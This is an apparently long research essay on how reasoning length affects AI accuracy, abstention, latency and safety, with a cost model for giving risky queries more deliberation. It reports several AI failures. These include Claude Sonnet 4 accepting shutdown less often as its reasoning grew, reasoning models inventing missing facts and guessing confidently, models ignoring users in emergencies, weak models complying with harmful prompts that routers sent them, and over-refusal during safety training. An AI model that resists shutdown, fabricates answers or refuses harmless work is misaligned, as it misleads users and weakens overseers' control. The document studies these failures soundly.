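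Even with this limit, an instant answer may not use everything the model knows, because a fact can be in the weights and still be hard to retrieve in one step. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that recalling related facts can help a model reach the right one, if the related facts are true. On a checked version of SimpleQA, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct intermediate facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Some of the gap arises because models produce more false facts on hard questions, but a gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

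Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some thinking can be better than none, and that the gains level off only as models think for longer. But thinking can introduce errors even when it helps overall. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares answers from the same weights with thinking on and off, and finds that thinking corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong.

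Thinking can make a model less likely to guess. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about 15% of factual questions with thinking on and 7.7% with it off, while most other models declined about equally often in both modes. When Sonnet 4 declined a question only with thinking on, its reasoning usually began with a reminder that it should be careful and might need to look the information up. This reminder seems to be a learned habit that disappears when thinking is off.

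Results for more recent models vary less with reasoning effort. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against an artificial world whose true state is known. GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8% with no reasoning, 5.0% at low and medium effort and 4.8% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at maximum effort, largely because its error rate on questions about cause and effect rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. According to thezvi's summary in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's system card for that model describes the older pattern, in which higher effort often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer.

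Some mistakes hardly depend on whether a model reasons before answering. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B detect statistically impossible numbers in a source. The models treated such sources almost exactly like sources with valid numbers, with thinking on or off.

### What training to reason does

Each comparison so far has held the model fixed. Training a model to reason can separately change its honesty, and the evidence on this is more consistent but less encouraging.

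*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential information. In one example, a user whose dog was prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram asks how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight. A good response asks for the weight or explains why it matters. The researchers created other questions by deleting necessary information from ordinary maths and science problems.

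To see what training to reason does, they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models that they came from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B started as Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 started as Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions were 24% worse on average at recognising that they shouldn't give a definite answer. They did worse even in maths and science, which their training had emphasised. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a confident answer. (An automated judge scored the responses, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample, so small differences in the benchmark mean little.)

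Kirichenko and colleagues then varied how many tokens the two reasoning models could use. Larger budgets raised accuracy on questions that had answers. Training to reason had already made these models worse at admitting that a question had no answer, and larger budgets generally made them worse still.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models fabricated more than other models did, but a larger reasoning budget did not make this worse, and gpt-oss-20b fabricated less at medium effort than at low. That last result is less certain because the model often ran out of tokens before finishing at medium and high effort.

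*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to say when it cannot. Similarly, some models detect that a request is harmful and comply anyway. If models often detect the problem already, giving them more time to detect it will not help much.

A likely cause is the reward. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, developers commonly give a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then earns nothing, while a guess with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer instead cost $k$ points, a guess would be worth

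$$p - k(1-p)$$

and the model would do better to abstain whenever $p$ was below $k/(1+k)$. With $k=1$, that means abstaining below 50%. AbstentionBench offers some support for this explanation. Its researchers followed the Tülu 3 models through successive stages of training, and the stage that used reinforcement learning on checkable answers made abstention worse.

The same kind of reward leaves a model's numerical confidence too high. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models in two ways. One version of each model learned by reinforcement to reason before deciding, and the other learned from labelled examples to decide directly. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its final word, such as "safe" or "unsafe".

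On a content moderation test, the original 8-billion-parameter model was 81.8% accurate, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 17.3 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 88.8% and narrowed the gap to 10.7 points. The directly trained version was almost as accurate, at 88.1%, with a gap of 3.9 points. On XSTest, which neither version had trained on, the direct version was slightly more accurate (86.8% against 86.2%) and had half the gap.

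The original models were already overconfident, and reinforcement learning didn't fix this. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to higher accuracy. Once a model has written several sentences concluding that a message is unsafe, the final word just repeats that conclusion, so its probability is close to 1 even if the argument was weak. The researchers examined 64 samples of reasoning per question and found no well-calibrated ones that training could reward. They instead adjusted the probability of the final word directly, which cut the gap by up to 9 points at about the same accuracy.

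A filter acts on this probability, which may differ from the confidence a chatbot expresses to a user. The two versions also differ in their training and in whether they reason, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters more. For a company choosing a moderation filter, though, the fast version was only slightly less accurate, by under one point, and much better at identifying which cases to pass to someone else.

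Pressure for shorter reasoning may even help when applied during training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models write at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, and still tend to guess. The paper attributes both behaviours to reasoning training, based on comparisons with chat versions of the same models. Rewarding the models for efficient reasoning made them better at recognising when not to answer.

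## When does longer deliberation do harm?

Larger reasoning budgets made several models more likely to guess when the right response was "I don't know." Longer deliberation can also make a good answer arrive too late, or lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one. Faster hardware would fix the delay, but not the errors that come from how the model was trained to use the time.

### Algebra in an emergency

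*MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would put a maths problem aside when the person asking was in danger. It combined 10 algebra problems with 15 descriptions of the user's situation, from a noisy airport to an overdose, a cobra bite and a failed parachute. After the description, each of the 150 prompts continued with "Anyway" and a request for help with the assignment. A response counted as a refusal if it had no boxed final answer, the usual format for maths results.

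In the most urgent situations, Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly 80% of the time, often telling the user to call for help. Qwen3-32B hardly ever refused and solved more than 90% of the problems. When a user mentioned a numb face and a smell of burnt toast (popularly thought to be a sign of a stroke), Qwen3-32B's reply began, "Okay, let's solve this polynomial." Reasoning models often took 10 to 15 seconds to answer, even in the worst emergencies.

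For someone with a snakebite, those 15 seconds matter much less than whether the answer mentions an ambulance. GPT-4.1 nano also almost completely ignored the emergencies. The paper groups it with the reasoning models, but it answers without a reasoning phase, so time spent reasoning can't explain its failure.

Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards a model for solving problems and almost never for leaving a solvable one alone. They present this as a hypothesis, since they couldn't inspect how companies had trained the models. But it fits another result, in which a system prompt telling the models to put the user's safety above everything else made Llama and Gemini refuse more often but hardly affected Qwen3.

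The scoring is harsh on some models. Claude and Gemini often told the user to call 911, solved the problem anyway and ended with another warning. This counts as a failure because the reply includes a boxed answer, but if the warning comes first, the user waits only for the hidden reasoning before seeing it. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, found that models fell furthest short when they needed to act rather than hold back. A test that looks only for harmful answers would miss failures to act.

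### Missed deadlines

A model can also fail a task just by being late. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated phone whose clock keeps running while they think. In one task, the model has to ask some colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed at three levels of effort.

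| GPT-5's effort | Ordinary multi-step tasks | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 at high effort completed 34.4% of the time-sensitive tasks when the researchers stopped the clock while it was thinking. With the clock running, it was too late on all the tasks it could otherwise complete.

Even here, training makes a difference. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained copies of one small Qwen3 model to play the arcade games Frogger and Snake. The game waited while one copy reasoned, but for another it moved on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen a move.

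The researchers then cut the limit from 400 tokens per game step to 50. The copy trained on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward. The copy trained on games that kept running lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones. This second copy also had extra help, including updated views of the game while it was still reasoning and a limit that tightened gradually during training. But in Snake, just switching to training on games that kept running raised the score at 50 tokens from 0.02 to 0.55, and the other techniques raised it to 0.85.

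A copy of the model that never reasoned was unaffected by the time limit but played poorly at every speed. So the best response to a tight deadline was to reason briefly and at the right moments, and the model could learn this only by practising under a tight deadline.

### Decisions that go out of date

Many systems have to make decisions continuously rather than by a single deadline. For example, a call centre's software may have to decide, second by second, whether to pause the recording because a customer is about to read out a card number. Each decision stays in force until the next one replaces it, so a decision that was right when the model started thinking can be wrong by the time it takes effect.

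Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, score a model by the share of time for which the decision in force is right. If $d(t)$ is the decision in force at time $t$, $y^*(t)$ is the right decision at that moment and $H$ is the length of the session, this in-force accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{H}\int_0^H \mathbf{1}\,[\,d(t)=y^*(t)\,]\,dt$$

The benchmark has eight invented sessions, two each for a call centre, a programmer's editor, an assembly station and a speaker controlling slides by voice. The right decision changes about 22 times in a two-minute session. A model that always reaches the right decision two seconds late loses two seconds at the start and two at every change. This adds up to about 46 seconds, so the model is right about 62% of the time.

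Lin and Wang tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra, with low reasoning effort and with none. They also tested the decision model Jev, and GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the lowest setting it accepts. The in-force scores are averaged over sessions that update every 0.5 to 8 seconds.

| Model | Median latency | Right, ignoring time | Right while in force |
|---|---|---|---|
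| Luna, low effort | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| Luna, no reasoning | 1.31 s | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Terra, low effort | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| Terra, no reasoning | 1.36 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| Astra, low effort | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |

Without reasoning, Luna's untimed accuracy fell by 46.4 points, and its in-force accuracy fell too. Terra's untimed accuracy fell by 13.9 points, but its in-force accuracy rose by 3.4. Terra's gain is about as large as the variation between its three low-effort runs, so it is much less certain than Luna's loss. Like Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse on both measures with thinking turned off, dropping from 95.3% to 25.6% untimed and from 36.6% to 19.4% in force.

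Speed therefore helps only if the model's judgment survives it. Lin and Wang show that in-force accuracy is roughly

$$A \approx U \times O$$

where $U$ is the model's accuracy ignoring time and $O$ is the in-force accuracy of a perfect decider with the same delays. Dropping reasoning raised $O$ by about 22% for Terra and lowered $U$ by 15%, a small net gain. For Luna, $O$ rose by 37% and $U$ fell by 52%.

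Whether reasoning helps or hurts also depends on how fast the world changes. When the world updated every second, Terra was right 41% of the time without reasoning and 28% with it. Accuracy was the same either way with updates every three seconds, and with updates every four seconds it was 75% with reasoning and 72% without.

Jev leads this table mainly because it is fast, but it makes mistakes that a little reasoning avoids. In one session, a customer is put on hold and the rules say when to return to the call. A staff member immediately says that the customer "has waited long enough already". In the run that Lin and Wang describe, Jev chose to return at once, while Luna, Terra and Astra, all at low effort, waited until the set time.

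Most refusals don't go out of date like this. A harmful request is just as harmful after a minute's thought, and a chatbot that takes the minute only makes the user wait. In-force accuracy matters more for a system that watches a changing situation, such as a monitor on an agent that is already acting.

### Thinking longer and getting it wrong

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led study, provides the most direct evidence that extra reasoning can spoil a good answer. The researchers designed tasks to bring out this failure after finding little sign of it on standard arithmetic tests.

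In the simplest task, the model reads that it has two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was maths and to about 80% when it was code. Its reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant details, as if everything in the prompt had to be useful. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed steady on the maths version and improved with more reasoning effort on the code version.

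Familiar wording could also lead models to start solving the wrong problem. One question mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and started solving it, although the answer is one room.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best in the real data, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors. Showing it the habits and grades of a few other students largely fixed this.

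On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, models' longer attempts were less accurate when the models decided for themselves how long to reason, but the results were mixed when the researchers set the length.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* offers a good explanation for this difference. Confusion may cause both the long reasoning and the errors, as it may have in the attacks on OpenAI's o1 models.

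In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split each model's answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent with one another. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors more consistent, though this effect was weaker. Unusual length may therefore be a sign of inconsistent errors without causing them.

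The objection can't explain all the results on the counting task. When the prompt contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers. It didn't fall when the researchers set the budget, so confusion may well have caused R1's drop. Opus 4's accuracy fell in both tests, though some of that fall could come from the prompts, which asked for more reasoning with words such as "ultrathink" and may have encouraged the model to look for complications. o3's results show that extra time doesn't always lower accuracy.

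*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured accuracy at successive points in the reasoning of six open models. Their final accuracy was between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points below the highest they reached during reasoning. This gap probably overstates the loss, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck. A company also can't stop a model at its peak without a way to recognise it.

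Misleading material seems to make longer reasoning riskier. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared short and long answers on four benchmarks. Without distracting text, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. With distracting text, they were less accurate on all four for every model tested. The models chose their own answer lengths, so confusion could again partly explain both the longer answers and the errors.

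Gema and colleagues also gave models 15 sets of questions about safety. In one set, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning grew longer. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for R1. Most of the other sets showed no clear trend. Sonnet 4's responses often included the caveat that its preference might not be real. A multiple-choice answer about being switched off is also weak evidence of what a model would do.

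Longer reasoning is less of a concern in newer models, at least on the tasks that researchers have tried. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while the older Sonnet 4.5 did not. On the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), extra reasoning helped little. GPT-5.5 improved only from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly a hundred times the cost per question, and spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no gain. The models were failing to get the right evidence from the image. Neither test used the distractions that misled Opus 4, so newer models could still have that weakness.

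Longer reasoning can also make a model easier to attack when outsiders can see it, as Wu and colleagues found.

### Can a pause buy time?

The standard reply to worries about lateness is that a system can pause, or give a safe holding answer, while it keeps thinking. This is good advice for an agent about to delete a database or send a payment, because a 30-second delay usually does little harm.

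Longer deliberation does harm when doing nothing is itself dangerous. In StreamDecisionBench, each decision stays in force until the model makes a new one, so a slow model in effect pauses at every step. Astra's answers were almost perfect, but the decision in force was out of date 47% of the time. If the last decision was to record a call, for example, recording continues while the customer reads out a card number and the model is still deliberating.

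A holding answer also has to be reasonably good. Lin and Wang replayed their recordings to simulate pairs in which a fast model answers first and a slower one corrects it. The best pair combined Astra with a decision model from Perplexity and scored 69.5%, up from 63.4% for the decision model alone. But when they paired Terra, running without reasoning, with a weak decision model that was right only 23% of the time, the score fell from Terra's own 55.5% to 47.0%, because the weak model's wrong answers kept replacing decisions that were still right.

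Corrections can arrive too late to be useful. With an update every second, Jev alone was right 56.7% of the time. Letting low-effort Terra overwrite Jev's newer answers with corrections to older ones cut accuracy to 49.4%. Rejecting the outdated corrections restored it to 56.7%, but then Terra contributed nothing.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) proposes a closer partnership called AgileThinker, in which a fast model chooses each move while reading a slower model's unfinished reasoning. Schneider and colleagues found that, on familiar tasks in the arcade games, AgileThinker lost 60% of its reward under the tightest time limit, while the slow model alone lost at least 97%. AgileThinker still scored far below the model that had been trained under time limits.

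Asking a person in danger to wait while the system reasons doesn't help them. A useful holding answer would tell them to call an ambulance, but the system can only give it if it recognises the emergency before the long reasoning begins. Ending conversations is no safer if the system ends the wrong ones. *DistressBench* found that one commercial model returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

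## How should deliberation be divided between ordinary and risky queries?

Extra reasoning improves some decisions, leaves others unchanged and makes a few worse, so giving every query the same amount wastes time. Most chatbot users want things like a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, and a small minority ask for things that could hurt somebody. A company with limited reasoning time to allocate has to choose which queries get more, usually before it knows which are risky.

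### The value of computation

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the theory behind this choice to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve a decision. Good was thinking of chess programs, which can't examine every line of play.

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, developed the idea into a general theory. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain it with a chief executive who is about to close some factories but could first spend a week running a simulation. Closing them is her default action, the one she would take if she had to act now. The value of computation is the expected improvement in her decision minus the cost of the delay:

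$$V(S) = E[U(a_S)] - E[U(a)] - TC(|S|)$$

Here $S$ is the simulation, $a$ is the default action, $a_S$ is the action she would choose after running it, $U$ measures how good the outcome is, and $TC(|S|)$ is the loss from waiting for as long as $S$ takes. She should keep running the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive expected net value, then act. If she would close the factories whatever the simulation showed, running it would only waste a week.

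*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to models' reasoning. Following it exactly would mean estimating the value of every possible next step, which also takes time. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) points out that resources spent deciding how to think are no longer available for thinking. A busy service therefore needs a rule it can work out in advance.

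### A rule for how long to think

Suppose that a model's chance of making a mistake falls exponentially with thinking time $T$. The expected cost of a query is then

$$L e_0 e^{-kT} + cT$$

- $e_0$ is the chance of a mistake if the model answers at once.
- $k$ is how quickly thinking removes mistakes.
- $L$ is the cost of a mistake.
- $c$ is the cost of one second of waiting, in the same units as $L$.

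Another second of thinking reduces the expected loss at a rate of $kLe_0e^{-kT}$, which shrinks as time passes. The model should stop when this rate has fallen to $c$, so the best thinking time is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{kLe_0}{c}$$

If $kLe_0$ is no greater than $c$, even the first moment of thinking costs more than it saves, and the best time is zero.

With $k=0.5$, $e_0=0.2$ and $c=0.01$, the model gets one query in five wrong if it answers at once, and each second of thinking removes about 39% of the remaining mistakes. If $L$ is 0.05 for an ordinary query, a mistake is as bad as five seconds of waiting. Then $kLe_0$ is 0.005, which is less than $c$, so the query gets no extra time. If $L$ is 100 for a risky query, a mistake is as bad as nearly three hours of waiting. An AI agent might do that much damage by deleting an afternoon's work. The best thinking time is then $2\ln 1{,}000$,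 or 13.8 seconds, enough for about 690 reasoning tokens at 50 a second. This reduces the chance of a mistake from 20% to 0.02%.

If 1% of queries are risky and the company can identify them perfectly, the average delay across all queries is only 0.14 seconds.

The best deliberation time grows slowly with the stakes because it depends on the logarithm of $L$. Multiplying $L$ by ten adds 4.6 seconds, and a mistake a million times as serious as the risky one would justify 41 seconds instead of 13.8. A company therefore needs only a rough estimate of $L$, as long as it doesn't mistake a risky query for an ordinary one.

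### When the screen makes mistakes

In practice, a company has to identify risky queries with a screen, such as a guard model or a decision model. Suppose the screen catches 90% of risky queries and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and every flagged query gets 13.8 seconds of deliberation. The screen then flags 5.85% of all queries, so the average delay rises to 0.81 seconds. Ordinary queries account for about 85% of the total delay.

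The effect on mistakes is much larger. If the screen catches a share $H$ of risky queries, the error rate on risky queries is

$$H e_0 e^{-kT} + (1-H)e_0$$

With $H=0.9$ this is about 2%, a hundred times the rate with perfect identification. Almost all of it comes from the second term, the queries that the screen missed and the model answered at once. Thinking longer about flagged queries can't reduce that term.

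Doubling the time for flagged queries to 27.6 seconds would double the average delay but lower the error rate on risky queries only from 2.02% to 2.00%. Raising the screen's catch rate from 90% to 95% would halve the error rate and add less than a hundredth of a second to the average delay. The company could also lower the threshold on its existing screen, which might then catch 95% of risky queries and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, with $d'$ unchanged. That would also halve the error rate, but add 0.7 seconds to the average delay.

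The missed queries start to dominate when $T$ exceeds

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{H}{1-H}$$

which is 4.4 seconds for this screen. Beyond that point, the screen is the better place to look for improvements.

The best time for flagged queries is also no longer 13.8 seconds, which was calculated for queries known to be risky. Only 15% of flagged queries are risky, so the average loss from a mistake on one is about 15, and the best time is 10.1 seconds. Roughly one in 940 unflagged queries is risky, which is enough to justify 0.9 seconds of thinking on all of them. The table compares these policies by their total loss from mistakes and waiting.

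| Policy | Average delay | Error on risky queries | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra time | 0 s | 20% | 210 |
| 4.7 s for every query | 4.7 s | 1.9% | 67 |
| Imperfect screen, 13.8 s if flagged | 0.81 s | 2.0% | 38 |
| Imperfect screen, 10.1 s if flagged, 0.9 s if not | 1.43 s | 1.4% | 34 |
| Perfect screen, 13.8 s if flagged | 0.14 s | 0.02% | 11 |

In the second row, every query gets the best single time. This protects people about as well as the imperfect screen but takes nearly six times as long. If the screen's catch rate fell below about 75%, though, giving every query 4.7 seconds would be better than giving time only to flagged ones.

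The table omits the time the screen itself takes. A screen that delayed every query by 0.3 seconds would add twice as much delay as deliberation does under perfect identification.

### How good are real screens?

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that sorts bug reports by how much harm a failed fix could do, from spoiled formatting to a silently corrupted database. A small Qwen model read 300 real reports from open-source software and predicted whether the consequences of a failed fix would be low, medium or high. It caught 39 of the 44 high-consequence cases and wrongly flagged 45 of the other 256.

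That catch rate of 88.6% is close to the one in the worked example, but the false-alarm rate of 17.6% is much higher. If 1% of queries were risky, about one flag in 21 would be correct, and the average delay would be 2.5 seconds.

The catch rate is probably too high as well, because the same Qwen model assigned the reference labels and was given the correct fix when it did so. Against those labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught only 23 of the 44. When a DeepSeek model relabelled the reports, it put 55% of them in the top category, compared with Qwen's 15%. The models apply different standards for what counts as risky, so a catch rate depends heavily on which one assigns the labels.

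More encouragingly, neither Qwen nor Claude rated any of the 44 cases as low-consequence, so every case they missed went into the middle category. A company could give that category a moderate amount of time. In the worked example, spending 4.6 seconds on the missed queries would cut the error rate on risky queries from 2% to about 0.2%. But Qwen put more than half of the reports in the middle category, and spending 4.6 seconds on half of all queries would add 2.3 seconds to the average delay.

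Screens may do worse on kinds of harm that their developers didn't foresee. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested routers that send each request to the model they predict will handle it most safely. On categories of harm left out of their training, the routers had a median advantage of zero over always using the model that was safest on the training data. The routers usually chose that same model for every request.

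The worked example also assumes that the missed queries are no harder than the caught ones. But people sometimes disguise risky requests as ordinary ones, and a disguise that gets past the screen may well get past the main model too. If the model wrongly answered half of the missed queries instead of a fifth, the error rate on risky queries would be 5%.

### Risk is not difficulty

Many systems that ration reasoning do so by a query's difficulty rather than its risk. Kassenaar and colleagues trained a small model to choose its own reasoning length by rewarding correctness and brevity, but the reward had no term for how much a mistake would matter. *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model stop trying new answers once enough of them agree, regardless of the stakes.

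In the formula, $L$ measures risk, while difficulty affects $e_0$ and $k$. A blunt request for instructions to poison someone is risky but easy to judge. If a model's instant answer to such requests is wrong less than once in 5,000 times, the formula gives them no extra time even at $L=100$. Confirming an error rate that low would take about 15,000 tests without a mistake. A hard puzzle that the model usually gets wrong may need only a second or two, because a wrong answer would do little harm. Long deliberation should go to queries that are dangerous, uncertain and likely to become clearer with thought, which could include an instruction to an agent to "clean up the old customer records".

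He and colleagues found almost no relationship between risk and difficulty in their bug reports, with correlations between −0.11 and +0.05 depending on how they labelled consequences. Sending the hardest tasks to stronger systems was also wasteful, because those systems often failed on them too. They show that it is best to prioritise tasks by the consequence of a failure multiplied by the gain from extra computation. This is another form of the formula's rule, since the gain from another second of thinking is also proportional to $L$.

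Their results on competition maths were the opposite. Harder problems gained more from a stronger model, and ranking by difficulty worked better until the worst mistakes were somewhere between 10 and 30 times as bad as the least serious ones.

Confusing risk with difficulty can be dangerous as well as wasteful. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested routers designed to save money by sending simple queries to a weaker model. Two of the three open routers sent more than 90% of plainly harmful prompts to the weaker model, but sent nearly all simple maths and coding queries to GPT-4o. Plainly harmful prompts are simple, so the routers were right in one sense, but the weaker model complied with them and GPT-4o refused. Those prompts needed a model with better safety training, which more thinking time wouldn't have supplied.

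Without any screen, reasoning models showed only a weak tendency to spend more effort where more was at stake, according to He and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20.5% more reasoning for high-consequence bugs than for low-consequence ones, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 31.4% more. Qwen3-8B showed no relationship between a bug's consequences and the amount of reasoning.

Telling models the stakes didn't help much either. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models maths exams in which 5, 10 or 20 questions shared one token budget and each question showed its point value. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens for the later ones. With 20 questions, effort had a correlation of −0.48 with a question's position but only 0.11 with its point value. When told to plan, the models spread their effort over more questions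 but didn't favour the valuable ones any more than before.

A model taking these exams is more like an agent working through a list of jobs than a chatbot, which usually sees one user's query at a time. In either case, a company probably can't rely on the model to divide its reasoning according to risk.

### When thinking doesn't reduce mistakes

The formula's weakest assumption is that error falls steadily with time. For many refusals, the outcome is mostly fixed before the reasoning starts, so $k$ may be close to zero. Where longer reasoning makes a model worse, $k$ is negative and the optimal extra time is zero.

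He and colleagues found little benefit from longer thinking even on software bugs. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 80 tasks at five thinking budgets, rising from 1,024 to 16,000 tokens, and its success rates were 10.0%, 6.4%, 10.0%, 15.0% and 10.0%. Making several separate attempts at the same task helped far more. In a larger sample, the model solved 14.2% of tasks with one attempt and 37.0% at least once in eight attempts.

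That method works when a test can pick out the successful attempt, but there is no such test for refusals. A company could have the model refuse whenever any of eight attempts was a refusal, but this lower threshold would increase over-refusal.

The best thinking time depends much more on $k$ than on $L$. For the risky query in the example, it is 13.8 seconds when $k$ is 0.5, about a minute and a half when $k$ is 0.05, and nearly eight minutes when $k$ is 0.005. At 0.0005 it drops to zero. A company that misjudges $k$ could therefore spend minutes on thinking that achieves almost nothing.

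Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy never spends more on computation, on average, than perfect information would be worth. In the example, this caps the average thinking time at $Le_0/c$, whatever the value of $k$. The cap is 2,000 seconds for a risky query and one second for an ordinary one.

Suppose that 15 of the 20 percentage points of error on risky queries come from requests whose wording doesn't reveal the person's intent. Thinking can remove only the other five, so $e_0$ in the formula becomes 0.05. The best time is still 11 seconds, and the error rate afterwards is still 15%. Asking the user a question or giving a partial answer would probably help more.

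Hay and colleagues show that stopping rules based only on the benefit of the next step of thinking tend to end deliberation too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one step. On an encoded request, where the benefit of thinking comes all at once, such a rule would end deliberation at the start.

The formula is simple partly because each extra second helps less than the one before. According to Schut and Wooldridge, Boddy and Dean proved that a simple procedure can divide time optimally among several problems with such diminishing returns. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that without this condition, dividing time among several problems is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large case.

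It is also hard to predict which queries will benefit from more deliberation. He and colleagues asked two models to forecast how much a stronger system would help with each bug, and the forecasts were almost unrelated to the actual gains. Another model's assessment of a failed first attempt modestly predicted whether further attempts would succeed. These results favour giving a flagged query a little time, checking the output, and then deciding whether to continue, which is closer to Russell and Wefald's original rule than setting a fixed time in advance.

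### Who waits and who is harmed

The formula adds the burden of waiting to the harm from a mistake, as if both fell on the same person. That is roughly true when an agent might delete its user's own files. But if someone asks for a script to defraud a pensioner, the delay affects the user, while a mistake would harm the pensioner.

A company notices when users leave because of delays, but much of the harm from a wrong answer may fall on strangers. If the company counts only 1% of that harm, $L$ falls from 100 to 1 in its calculation. The best time for risky queries then drops from 13.8 seconds to 4.6, and their error rate rises from 0.02% to 2%, even with a perfect screen. If the company counts only 0.1%, it gives risky queries no extra time.

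How much harm a mistake does also depends on where the model is used, which a screen often can't detect from the query. He et al. had a DeepSeek model rate the severity of 100 bugs from 0 to 100. The average was 23 when the software was a hobby project and 65 when it controlled safety-critical industrial equipment. The ranking also changed, and only 36% of the bugs in the top quarter in one setting were in the top quarter in the other. A company that sells a model to many businesses would need each of them to say how harmful mistakes would be in its setting.

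False alarms also affect users unevenly. The average delay is only 0.81 seconds because most users wait no extra time, but a nurse who often asks about lethal doses, or a security researcher who asks about malware, might repeatedly wait 13.8 seconds.

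## How well do systems that give risky queries more deliberation work?

Developers can train a model to adjust how long it reasons about each request. Other systems vary how many layers each token passes through, run a compute-intensive safety check only on suspicious traffic, or pass the conversation to a different model. All of these methods depend on a quick guess about which queries need the extra effort.

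### Teaching a model when to think longer

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe a training method called TARS, which they tested on a small Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion weights. They first trained the model on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning about harmful requests. They kept this round short because the examples only had to teach the form of reasoning, and heavier training left the model with less variety for later training to build on.

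They then gathered 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Some were harmful, including attacks aimed at the half-trained model's weak spots. Others were ordinary instructions or ambiguous requests that look toxic but aren't. They mixed the two because a model that sees only harmful prompts can get the maximum reward by refusing everything. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the responses got shorter and the model started refusing harmless requests too.

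The reward for a response was

$$r = f \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{harmful prompt, } m < 0.1 \\ 1-m & \text{harmful prompt, } m \ge 0.1 \\ h & \text{harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

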